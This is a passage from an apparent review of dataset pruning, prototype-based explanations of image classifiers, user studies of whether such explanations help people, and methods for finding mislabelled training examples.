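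The results for hard questions come from several datasets that differ in more than size. The model trained on 10,000 examples did better than the one trained on 114,000, so something besides size must have affected the results.

### Embeddings, selection rules and random subsets

Du and colleagues treated the representation of examples and the selection rule as separate choices, and trained more than 1,200 small language models to compare combinations of the two. Rules that used the models' embeddings, including one that chose examples far from cluster centres, did no better than random selection on any task. Fine-tuning the model before computing the embeddings hardly helped. Rules that used gradients did better on most tasks.

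Sorscher and colleagues kept most of their data, which may explain why their success with cluster distances on ImageNet seems to contradict this result. Du and colleagues found that selecting difficult examples by loss or self-influence (an example's effect on its own prediction) was competitive only when they kept more than 30% of the data. With less, the models did about as well as guessing.

For images, the best embedding depends on the dataset and the selection rule. *Foundation Model Insights and a Multi-Model Approach* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several embeddings using four rules and three subset sizes, which gave twelve comparisons per dataset. Embeddings from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were best in nine of the twelve for photographs of pet breeds, six for CIFAR-10, and only four for a version of CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels. Even for the pet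 photographs, the best pretrained model varied with the rule, and a model that was good at recognising the breeds didn't necessarily select the best training images.

The top of a difficulty ranking can be as repetitive as the top of a typicality ranking. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization*, choose a set of $p$ examples that maximises

$$\sum_{z} X_z I(z)-\alpha\sum_{z,s}K_{z,s}X_zX_s,$$

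where $X_z$ is 1 if example $z$ is in the set and 0 if not, $I(z)$ is its difficulty score, and $K_{z,s}$ is the similarity of two examples. MMD-critic also penalises similarity within the chosen set, but it rewards resemblance to the rest of the data instead of difficulty.

Suppose images A and B have scores of 0.90 and 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95, while C has a score of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.10 to each of them. Ranking by score would select A and B. With $\alpha=0.2$, and leaving out each image's similarity to itself, that pair has a value of 1.78 − 0.38 = 1.40. A and C have a value of 1.50 − 0.04 = 1.46, so the method selects them instead.

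Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared eleven selection methods on four image datasets, and their results depend strongly on subset size. Training on the 5% of CIFAR-10 images with the highest EL2N scores gave 15% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. The worst of 30 random subsets of that size gave 56%. These EL2N scores came from networks trained for a single epoch, but with scores from epoch 20 the method was still 26 to 30 percentage points less accurate than random selection. With at least half the data, keeping the images that networks forget most often was frequently the best method, though the methods differed little at those sizes.

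For small subsets, *herding* was often the most accurate method. It adds images one at a time so that their average embedding stays close to the average for the class, which is similar to what MMD-critic does. Herding's accuracy is the best evidence that a summary can be useful for training. It is also evidence against using the top of a typicality ranking, since herding chooses images for how well they match the class average together, rather than for how typical each one is.

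Herding had a small advantage and took a lot of computation. On 10% of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs, it was 3.9 points more accurate than random selection but took 2.65 times as long in total. Training on a random 14% would have been about as accurate, and the time spent on selection would have been enough to train on a random 30%. Liu and Han also made sixteen comparisons with fixed time budgets, and in every one the most accurate method was a simple one, either training on a random subset or making fewer passes over the full dataset.

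Earlier comparisons may have underrated herding because of a sign error in a widely used software library. The code added the image that moved the average furthest from its target instead of the one that brought it closest. Correcting the error raised accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% for models trained on 10% of CIFAR-10.

### Training value and explanatory value

In *Dataset Pruning from First Principles*, Schuller and Ganacim (2026) prune a dataset without ranking its examples. They divide it into equal blocks, swap examples so that similar ones end up in different blocks, and train on one block chosen at random. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity photographs, the method was on average at least as accurate as random selection at every size they tested.

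When a dataset of $N$ examples is divided into blocks of $k$, each example appears in exactly one block, so the plain 3, the flat-topped 3 and the 9 labelled as a 3 all have the same chance, $k/N$, of being in the training set. Researchers can use the method to find a good training set, but not to identify which examples are prototypical.

Training sets are also much larger than displays. Five percent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, while a person might look at ten. If 1% of a dataset were some unusual kind of image, a random training set of 2,500 would contain about 25 of them, but a random display of ten would contain none about 90% of the time. Random selection is therefore hard to improve on for training but may still be a poor way to show someone what a dataset contains.

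Typical images are often safe to remove from a training set because many others resemble them, and that resemblance also makes each one a good representative to show people. Someone viewing a typical dog image usually knows what dogs look like and wants to learn what the dataset contains or how the classifier behaves. The accuracy of a retrained network doesn't measure how well an image helps with either.

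## Experiments with people: do prototypes help them understand a classifier?

Researchers test whether prototypes help people by measuring whether those who see them prefer the classifier, trust its answers more, predict its answers more accurately, or notice more of its mistakes. The result depends on which of these they measure. More trust is harmful if it extends to wrong answers. In the experiments so far, people generally like having explanations and accept more of a classifier's answers when they have them. Improvements in predicting answers and noticing mistakes are less certain and depend on the task.

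### Sorting images into groups

The earliest experiments tested whether prototypes help people recognise a category, which is simpler than understanding a classifier. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, who invented MMD-critic, ran a small pilot study with ImageNet photographs. In each question, participants saw six related groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to match a new photograph to the right group as quickly and accurately as they could.

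Four men took part, and each used four kinds of display. One display showed 100 images per species. The other three showed equal numbers of images, which were prototypes, a mixture of prototypes and criticisms, or a random selection.

| Display | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| 100 images per species | 56% | 1.86 |
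| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |

Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Each man answered 21 questions, three of them for practice, which leaves 72 scored answers, or about 18 per display. Participants therefore got only about two more answers right with prototypes and criticisms than with prototypes alone, and they took 20 seconds longer per question. The advantage of prototypes over random images is larger but still comes from very few people. The talk slides that Jitkrittum reproduces give the number of participants as three instead of four.

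The pilot also had no display that combined prototypes with randomly chosen images, so criticisms may have helped because they showed what the prototypes missed, or because any more varied selection would have helped. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called the study preliminary and planned a larger one, but later papers still cite it as evidence that criticisms help. One of them, *SAMOSA* (2025), proposes a way to choose images for people to label. It suggests that atypical images might also help people label more accurately, but leaves this for future work.

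Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran a larger version of the task on Mechanical Turk. Workers saw six ImageNet classes, each represented by six images, and assigned a new image to one of the classes. The study compared three ways of choosing the images that represented each class. The first, Stock and Cisse's own method, attacked each image in small steps. Images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps could serve as prototypes, and images that it misclassified after one step could serve as criticisms. The second was MMD-critic. The third was a simple rule that took images with confidence above 0.9 as prototypes and images with confidence below 0.1 as criticisms.

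| Selection method | Six prototypes | Three prototypes and three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 55.02% | 57.06% |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% |
| Confidence | 52.44% | 49.36% |

With six random images, accuracy was 49.80%. Using criticisms as well as prototypes improved accuracy only with the adversarial method in Stock and Cisse's results, although they conclude that it "always helps". Replacing three prototypes with criticisms lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with MMD-critic and by 3.1 points with the confidence rule.

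All these differences could be due to chance. The 1,600 valid answers came from seven conditions, so each percentage is based on roughly 230 answers and has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and even the largest difference among the seven conditions, 7.7 points, is less than twice that. Every set of prototypes did 3 to 5 points better than random images, which is weak evidence that prototypes help. In the pilot, the advantage was 20 points.

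In both experiments, the right answer was the image's own group, so neither tested whether people could predict a classifier's output. Someone who has learned to tell a kit fox from a red fox may still be unable to predict when a network will confuse the two.

### Biases in a network's prototypes

Stock and Cisse also used prototypes and criticisms themselves, to look for unwanted patterns in what a network had learned. In ImageNet's "basketball" class, about 53% of the training images showed at least one black person and 55% showed at least one white person. The shares were 78% and 44% among the prototypes they inspected, and about 20% and 90% among the criticisms. The network therefore seemed to treat images of black players as typical of basketball, although the two groups appeared about equally often in the training images.

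To check this, they collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The network labelled every picture of a black person "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. Stock and Cisse suggest that black people may appear more often in the basketball images than in ImageNet's other classes, in which case skin colour would help identify the class despite the balance within it. The network also often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", and pictures of street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light".

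The prototypes alone could only suggest the bias, because skin colour might have been correlated with something else, such as indoor courts or professional uniforms. The photograph pairs make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since Stock and Cisse chose them by hand and photographs from the internet differ in many small ways. They also didn't compare their method with looking through the network's mistakes, so it isn't clear that prototypes were necessary to find the problem.

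### Predicting a classifier's answers

A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict its outputs for new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation made models more simulatable. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

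For the prototype explanations, Hase and Bansal built networks that give an input the class of its nearest prototype. Participants saw that prototype, the score for the predicted class, and up to six words or features that contributed most to the match. There were two tests:

- In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They returned to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and made the predictions again.
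- In the *counterfactual* test, participants saw an input, the model's answer and an edited version of the input, and predicted the answer to the edited version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original answer beside it.

The design makes the results unusually informative. Every participant had a baseline without explanations. The explanations never covered the inputs for which participants had to predict the model's answer, so they couldn't reveal it. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so people couldn't succeed just by working out the true label.

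In the counterfactual test, average accuracy was 63% without explanations, and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 18. They were the only explanation with a statistically significant effect. In the forward test, accuracy fell by 2.6 points with prototypes, which is well within the range of chance.

One of the edited reviews shows how a prototype could help. The original review described a film as bad but with a funny moment or two, and the model classified it as positive. Its nearest prototype described another film as not great but perfectly acceptable, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important. The edited version kept both words, which suggested that the model's prediction would stay the same, and it did. Five of six answers from people with prototypes or one of the other explanations were correct, up from three of six.

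Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, and some found this difficult. This matters for using a few prototypes as a general introduction to a classifier, because the forward test is closer to that use.

The positive result could also be due to chance. It is one of ten comparisons (five explanations in two tests), and if no explanation had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40%. Its p-value of 0.032 would not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

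A more recent experiment tested predictions about a driving program. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) studied a network that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated racing car. They added a layer that chooses actions by comparing the current scene with one prototype scene for each action, such as accelerating or turning left. Their method selects these prototypes automatically from the car's past driving.

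Two groups of 25 people took part. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 scenes. Ten scenes came from the standard track, where the car drove safely. The other ten had new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in them.

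The two groups gave similar ratings to the standard scenes. In the modified scenes, people who had seen prototypes gave lower safety ratings, closer to what actually happened, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang plot the difference but give no significance test.

If the difference is real, a simple explanation is that the prototypes show what ordinary driving looks like for this car, so a person can see that a road with red obstacles is unlike any of them. But the car failed in every unfamiliar scene and succeeded in every familiar one, so a participant could do well by distrusting anything unusual. A harder test would include unfamiliar scenes that the car handles safely. The wording for the other group may also have mattered, since "millions of simulations" could make a program sound reliable.

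### Noticing mistakes

People often use a classifier's answer as advice and have to decide whether to accept it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether explanations help with this decision. Their 320 participants saw an image with the network's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some also saw the three training images of the predicted class whose embeddings were nearest to that of the image they were judging. Others saw a heatmap marking the parts of the image that mattered most to the network. One set of test images came from all of ImageNet, and the other showed 120 dog breeds.

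| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and a GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and an Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people who saw the nearest images did best, and they did better than people who saw GradCAM heatmaps by a statistically significant margin. When the network gave a wrong label with low confidence, the nearest images often made the mistake obvious. For example, a bird that the network called a lorikeet lacked the blue and orange pattern of the lorikeets beside it. On the dog breeds, however, people who saw the nearest images did significantly worse than people who saw only the network's confidence.

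The test images were deliberately difficult. The network had labelled a third of them correctly and a third wrongly, and the remaining third were adversarial examples. A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dogs. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs too, weighting each kind of image by how often it occurs. By this estimate, the nearest images helped on ImageNet and gave the best result on dogs, at 82.9%. A rule that accepted the network's label when its confidence was at least 0.5 scored 81.1%.

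For dogs, the harm thus came mainly from the adversarial images. When an attack had changed the label to a similar breed, the nearest images of that breed looked almost identical to the dog being classified. A person who doesn't know the breeds would see three good matches and accept the wrong label.

Nguyen and colleagues chose these nearest images to resemble the new image rather than to represent the class, so they are not prototypes in the usual sense. Before each question, all participants also saw three fairly typical examples of the class, including those who were otherwise shown only the network's confidence. These examples were random training images that the network had classified correctly with at least 90% confidence. The experiment shows that, for everyday objects, images chosen to resemble the new one can be useful in addition to typical ones. It can't show whether typical images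 help, because every participant saw them.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw the nearest images got 76.7% right, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps got 68.0%. No researcher did the task without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind helped.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested networks that use prototypes to make their predictions, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Its 19 studies had 50 participants each. The studies used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

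In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions had been wrong, these rates would give about 60% accuracy, slightly better than guessing. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe wrong predictions. The evidence is clearer for GradCAM, where participants believed 67.2% of the wrong predictions, than for ProtoPNet, where the 53.6% is not clearly different from half. The researchers had no group without explanations, so they couldn't measure how much the explanations changed participants' trust.

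In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. When the network's own prediction was right, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with GradCAM heatmaps, compared with 25% for guessing. When the network's prediction was wrong, success with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, so the heatmaps gave almost no help in the cases where people most needed it. The researchers didn't test ProtoPNet or ProtoTree on wrong predictions, and prototypes might have done better there.

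The participants also saw simplified explanations. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, but the researchers showed mainly the matched image regions. ProtoTree can take ten steps to reach a decision, but participants worked through only the last two. The researchers acknowledge that bird experts might have done better.

Experiments on error detection also depend on the recorded labels, which can be wrong or incomplete. When Stock and Cisse showed workers the ImageNet images that a ResNet-101 had misclassified, at least four out of five workers often agreed that the network's label was relevant. Counting those labels as correct reduced the network's error rate from 22.7% to 9.5%. Many of the images showed several objects, and the network had named a different one from the recorded label. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found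 that about 63% of the medium-difficulty images that people misjudged when shown the nearest images had debatable labels, so some people who seemed to miss a mistake may have been right.

### Whether ProtoPNet's matches look alike

ProtoPNet matches image regions by the distance between their embeddings, and a person may see no likeness between the matched regions. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in two experiments in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They added specially designed noise to images in one and used JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces when it makes image files smaller, in the other. Both could mislead ProtoPNet's comparisons and produce explanations that made no sense to a person.

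The JPEG result is more worrying for everyday use, because compression is common and the problem can arise without an attack. If photos of one species are more heavily compressed than photos of another, a network could learn to match the compression while its explanation still appears to point at a beak or a wing.

Kim, Meister and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of matched regions. For ProtoTree, people's ratings correlated with the network's scores at only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the ratings correlated with the network's ranking at −0.25 and −0.52. The paper treats a negative value as agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the closest match. Neither ProtoPNet correlation was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that there is a gap between people's and the network's judgments of similarity. However, the reported p-values correspond to a correlation between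 only ten pairs of numbers, so the test could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised this experiment and designed another. They argued that people use rating scales inconsistently, and that two networks and one dataset were too few. They also objected to the rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around its prototypes, because a rectangle can include part of a bird even when the network is responding only to the background next to the bird. They instead outlined the area that the network responded to.

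The study tested six prototype networks and a method that finds recurring image parts without labels. It used images of birds, cars, and cats, dogs and similar animals. Workers on Mechanical Turk compared examples from two methods and could accept both, one or neither. The workers accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes as showing relevant parts of the object. They accepted 95.2% for TesNet, a later network designed to make the prototypes within a class more distinct from one another.

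The matches did much worse. Workers judged only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches and 43.0% of TesNet's to be similar. This is the most direct evidence that the problem Hoffmann and colleagues identified is general, since it came from ordinary images and several networks. It also shows that a repair can improve the prototypes without improving the matches much. For example, a person may clearly see that a prototype shows a wing but not understand why the network matched it to a patch of tail.

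Davoodi and colleagues then asked people to predict the network's answer from its ten strongest prototypes. Participants were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 92.9% for TesNet. These scores are compatible with the poor similarity results because participants could find the answer without looking at the birds. Each prototype came with a class number and a relative confidence, and the instructions told participants to look at those numbers, so they could choose the class that appeared most often and with the highest confidence. Hase and Bansal had designed their own tests to avoid this problem.

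Accurate predictions of this kind show that people can follow the last step of the calculation, the weighted sum, but not that they understand why an image matched its prototypes or could predict the answer for a new image without the scores. Even the last step can be too long to follow. Participants correctly predicted only 48.8% of the answers of ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes. In a separate check, Davoodi and colleagues kept only ProtoPool's top ten prototypes, and 12% of its decisions stayed the same. When they kept 100, 39% did. An explanation that shows ten prototypes would therefore usually leave out much of what determined the answer.

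Schlinge and colleagues describe several other proposed repairs: tracing similarity back to the image more accurately, illustrating each prototype with several training images instead of one, and examining why a network rates two patches as similar. Showing several images could clarify whether a prototype stands for a colour or a shape.

Schlinge and colleagues also built a library of 22 automatic measures, 13 of them new, to compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet. They evaluated ProtoPNet with and without the step that removes background prototypes. One of their four datasets has different backgrounds in training and testing, which lets them check whether prototypes stay on the animal. Such measures can compare many designs with little effort, but they can't show whether people understand the results. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, three common automatic measures of heatmap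 quality were almost unrelated to how well people did with the heatmaps. Measures for prototypes also need to be compared with people's performance.

### Preference and trust

Participants usually say they want explanations. In the MMD-critic pilot, they preferred prototypes with criticisms to random images or a display of 100 images per species. Kim, Meister and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk uses, such as driving. These averages cover heatmaps as well as prototypes, so they show a preference for explanations in general.

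People may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them understand the classifier. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's answer, and found no sign that participants predicted the model's answers more accurately when they gave higher ratings. For the income data, prototypes had the lowest average rating of the five explanations, at 4.2 out of 7, although they were the only kind that significantly improved accuracy in the counterfactual test. Poché and colleagues report that people in earlier user studies generally found similar examples more convincing than other explanations, but an explanation can be convincing even when the model's prediction is wrong.

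Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence about trust because some of their participants saw no explanation, only the network's confidence. People who saw the nearest images or heatmaps generally accepted more of the network's labels than this group did. On the adversarial dog images, they accepted more wrong labels.

Stock and Cisse found the same effect with another kind of explanation. They used adversarial attacks to reduce a network's accuracy on 20 ImageNet classes from 77% to 8%, then asked workers whether the network's new labels were relevant to the images. Workers agreed with 22.0% of the labels when they saw the whole image and 30.8% when they saw only the parts that had contributed most to the label. Sometimes those parts did contain the object the network had named, but in other cases showing only those parts just hid the surroundings that would have shown the label to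 be wrong. Stock and Cisse count the increase as a benefit because the explanations made the network's mistakes seem more reasonable, but it would be a disadvantage for someone whose job is to catch those mistakes.

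## Fault-finding tests: planted errors and audits of real datasets

If wrong labels and unusable images collect at the bottom of a typicality ranking, someone cleaning a dataset can start there and check only a small part of the data. Researchers have tested this in two ways. In a *planted-fault* test, they damage a clean dataset, for instance by changing 10% of the labels, and check whether the damaged examples get low scores. In an *audit*, they use the scores to flag examples in a real dataset and check whether those examples are faulty.

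A search for faulty examples can be judged by its *precision*, the share of flagged examples that are faulty, and its *recall*, the share of faulty examples that it flags. Researchers can measure both in a planted-fault test because they know where every fault is, but planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. An audit tests the search on real faults but measures only precision, since nobody knows how many faults remain among the unchecked examples.

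### Eight kinds of planted fault

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, built a toolkit called H-CAT that plants faults and measures how well 13 scores find them. The inventors of most of these scores had tested them only on random label errors, or had merely displayed some of the images that the scores picked out. H-CAT plants eight kinds of fault:

| Fault | How H-CAT makes it |
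|---|---|
| Random label error | changes the label to any other class, all equally likely |
| Asymmetric label error | makes some wrong classes more likely than others |
| Realistic label error | picks a class that people might confuse with the right one, such as "truck" for an automobile |
| Noisy image | adds random noise |
| Altered texture | detects edges and smooths the image |
| Foreign image | puts a CIFAR-10 photograph among the digits, or the reverse |
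| Shifted image | moves the object partly out of the frame |
| Magnified image | enlarges the image to twice its size |

A test with planted errors needs a dataset that has few wrong labels to begin with. Seedat and colleagues chose MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which fewer than 0.5% of the labels are wrong, and avoided ImageNet, in which over 5% are wrong.

The 13 scores include area under the margin, forgetting events, GraNd, EL2N and variance of gradients. Two others, Data Maps and Data-IQ, track the probability the network gives the recorded label during training. Another, which H-CAT calls prototypicality, is the distance between an image's embedding and the average embedding of its recorded class. Unlike distance to the nearest k-means centre, it uses the label. Seedat and colleagues left out scores that need repeated training, an extra model or extra data, which excludes the C-score and memorization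 scores.

The experiments covered over 14,000 setups, which varied the score, type of fault, dataset, network, random seed and proportion of faulty images. Random label errors and foreign images were much easier to find than realistic label errors and shifted or magnified images. A random error often produces an absurd label, such as "airplane" for a frog, whereas a realistic error, such as "truck" for an automobile, may fall on an image already close to the boundary between the two classes. Earlier results based on random label errors therefore probably overstate how well the scores would find real ones.

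The best general-purpose scores were Data Maps, Data-IQ and area under the margin, all of which track the network's output for the recorded label over training. Scores of the same type did not differ significantly. This is unsurprising for Data Maps and Data-IQ, because H-CAT ranks hard examples mainly by average confidence for both. GraNd did well when few images were faulty but fell behind when many were, and all the scores did worse as the faulty share approached half. The main findings also held for a set of chest X-rays whose labels several radiologists had checked.

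Seedat and colleagues give less clear advice on distance to the class average. They report that it detected realistic label errors very well, but they recommend distance-based scores mainly for finding altered images, not wrong labels.

Some planted faults also represent real ones poorly. Magnifying a digit makes the image unusual, but it doesn't produce a rare way of writing the digit, such as a 3 with a flat top. In H-CAT's example code, the table of realistic label errors maps 0 and 4 to themselves, so 0s and 4s chosen for mislabelling keep their correct labels. If the benchmark used the same table and counted these images as errors, no score could have detected them, and realistic errors would seem harder to find than they are.

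None of the 13 scores can be used on its own to identify which kind of fault a dataset has. A low score could result from a wrong label, an image that doesn't belong in the dataset, or a valid but rare example, and these call for different actions. Carlini and colleagues had separated some of these cases, finding memorized exceptions and uncommon submodes by looking for images on which several scores disagreed. Two later methods try to distinguish the cases more directly.

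### Wrong labels and rare examples

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) divide the training data into two halves. They train a network on the first half until it predicts the recorded label of every example there, then continue training on the second half only. For each example in the first half, the *learning time* is the epoch of first-stage training after which the network always predicts the recorded label, and the *second-split forgetting time* is the epoch of second-stage training after which it never predicts that label again.

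Suppose the first half of the training data contains a flat-topped 3 and a 9 mislabelled as a 3. The second half has thousands of correctly labelled 9s, and training on them soon changes the network's answer for the mislabelled one. If the second half has no flat-topped 3s, nothing in it directly contradicts what the network learned about the flat-topped 3, so the network forgets that image slowly.

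Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. The classifier forgets mislabelled examples first and rare ones eventually, but it keeps correctly classifying examples from groups that are merely harder to learn. The proof assumes that the second half of the data has no mislabelled or rare examples, and that the groups lie in unrelated directions.

In a test of the idea on real images, 10% of the examples were given a random wrong label. The table shows the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Random order would give 0.5.

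| Dataset | Second-split forgetting time | Accuracy during training | Confidence during training | Forgetting events | Forgetting and learning combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.386 | 0.997 |
| Imagenette | 0.931 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.300 | 0.926 |

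Maini and colleagues state that second-split forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset, but their figures show this only for Imagenette. Average confidence did slightly better on CIFAR-10, as did average accuracy on CIFAR-100. The ranking that combines learning time and forgetting time was best or joint best on all five datasets. Ranking by the number of forgetting events did worse than random order on three of them, probably because a network learns mislabelled examples so late that it has little time left to forget them.

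More importantly, the score should not flag valid examples just because they are rare. Maini and colleagues built a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 in which each class had five subgroups, with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Averaged over 20 random versions, learning time depended strongly on the size of an image's subgroup, while forgetting time hardly did. An image that the network learns late and forgets early is therefore probably mislabelled, while one that it learns late and retains is more likely to be rare or complex.

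Removing examples from the training set gave consistent results. When some CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, removing the images that the network forgot first improved test accuracy. Removing the images it learned last did little better than removing random ones, and did worse than random when more images were removed, because many of them were useful. However, the method depends on the learning rate in the second stage. At a very low rate, the network learns the second half without forgetting the first, and at a very high rate, it forgets everything.

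In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify the type of each example. They first collect 250 training examples of each of six known types: typical images, atypical images, images with random labels, images with added noise, foreign images, and pure noise with random labels. The typical and atypical images have the highest and lowest C-scores, respectively. They then train a network on these examples and the rest of the dataset, and record the loss on every example at every epoch.

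To classify another training image, the method finds the 20 known examples whose losses changed most similarly during training. If 13 of them have random labels, 5 are atypical and 2 are typical, the method gives the image a 65% probability of being mislabelled, 25% of being atypical and 10% of being typical.

On a further 250 examples of each type, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method identified the type correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy was 81.9% with only the four most distinct types. This higher figure doesn't show how well the method finds wrong labels, because the four types exclude images with random labels, which are hard to tell from foreign images.

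Even the 78% may be too high for real data. The typical and atypical test images came from the two ends of the C-score ranking, so the test left out the many images in between. ImageNet also has many wrong labels, and mislabelled images tend to have very low C-scores. Some of the "atypical" examples were therefore probably mislabelled, which would train the method to classify real labelling errors as atypical.

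The method is still useful for choosing which examples a person should check. Among the ImageNet images that it grouped with randomly labelled examples, Siddiqui and colleagues found wrongly labelled digital watches, images whose object was barely visible, and images of several objects that could have had several labels. The method can also correct labels during training by mixing the recorded label with the network's prediction, weighted by the estimated probability that the recorded label is wrong. At extremely high levels of label noise, this gave about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for a method designed for this purpose.

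### A review queue

An AUC of 0.94 sounds like a nearly solved problem, but it can go with low precision. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images. Of these, 250 (0.5%) have wrong labels, 2,500 (5%) are valid but rare, and the rest are ordinary. A score sends the most suspicious images to a reviewer:

| Type of image | In the dataset | Share sent to the reviewer | In the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 250 | 90% | 225 |
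| Valid but rare | 2,500 | 40% | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | 47,250 | 0.5% | 236 |

The queue has 1,461 images, of which 225 are errors, so precision is 15%. If images are ordered randomly within the queue and within the rest, the AUC of this ranking is 0.94, about the same as for second-split forgetting on CIFAR-10. The AUC is high despite the low precision because it compares errors with all the correct images, most of which are ordinary and easy to rule out.

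Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If 2,500 labels were wrong instead of 250, as might happen in a dataset like ImageNet, the same rates would give a queue of 3,475 images, 2,250 of them mislabeled, a precision of 65%. H-CAT's results suggest that recall also falls when errors are realistic. If the queue contained only half of the original 250 errors, precision would drop to 9%.

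The queue still saves a lot of time. At ten seconds per image, the reviewer can find 90% of the errors in about four hours, while checking the whole dataset would take 139 hours. A random sample of the same size, 1,461 images, would contain only about seven errors. A ranking is worth using even at 15% precision, as long as a person decides what to do with each image.

Deleting the queue without reviewing it, however, would remove 225 errors and 1,236 valid images, including 40% of the rare ones but only 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The loss is greatest when errors are scarce and rare cases are plentiful. If the rare images were red wedding dresses, the loss would also be easy to miss, because a test set from the same source would have few of them too.

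A score that separates errors from rare valid images would help with both problems. If only 5% of the rare images went to the reviewer, the queue would shrink to 586 images and precision would rise to 38%. Deleting the flagged images would still remove more valid images than errors, but far fewer rare ones.

An auditor who knows which minority to protect can also look for it directly. Siddiqui and colleagues applied their method to two image collections in which some groups are scarce, using examples with known groups for comparison. The method found minority examples at least as well as one that assumes a network learns them late. However, someone first has to label the groups in the comparison examples.

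The same reasoning applies to labelled text. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They print ten quickly forgotten sentences, all of which have wrong labels. For example, "Lacks depth" is labelled positive. Each error is easy to verify by reading the sentence, but ten examples don't show what precision a reviewer would get further down the list.

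Pretraining text for language models has no such labels, so an auditor must first decide what counts as a fault. A table, a page in a minority language and a corrupted file may all have a high loss, but only the corrupted file is clearly worth removing. Wrong answers aren't always faults either. Many of the worked solutions that s1 used for fine-tuning were wrong, and the model still got better at mathematics.

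### Faults that typical examples share

Checking the least typical examples first can miss a fault that is common enough to look normal. Suppose most of the X-rays of young children in a dataset come from one hospital, which puts a tag in the corner of each image. A network can learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. This is a *spurious correlation*, because the tag predicts the label in this dataset but has nothing to do with a child's age. The tagged images resemble each other and are easy to learn, so they may well score as typical.

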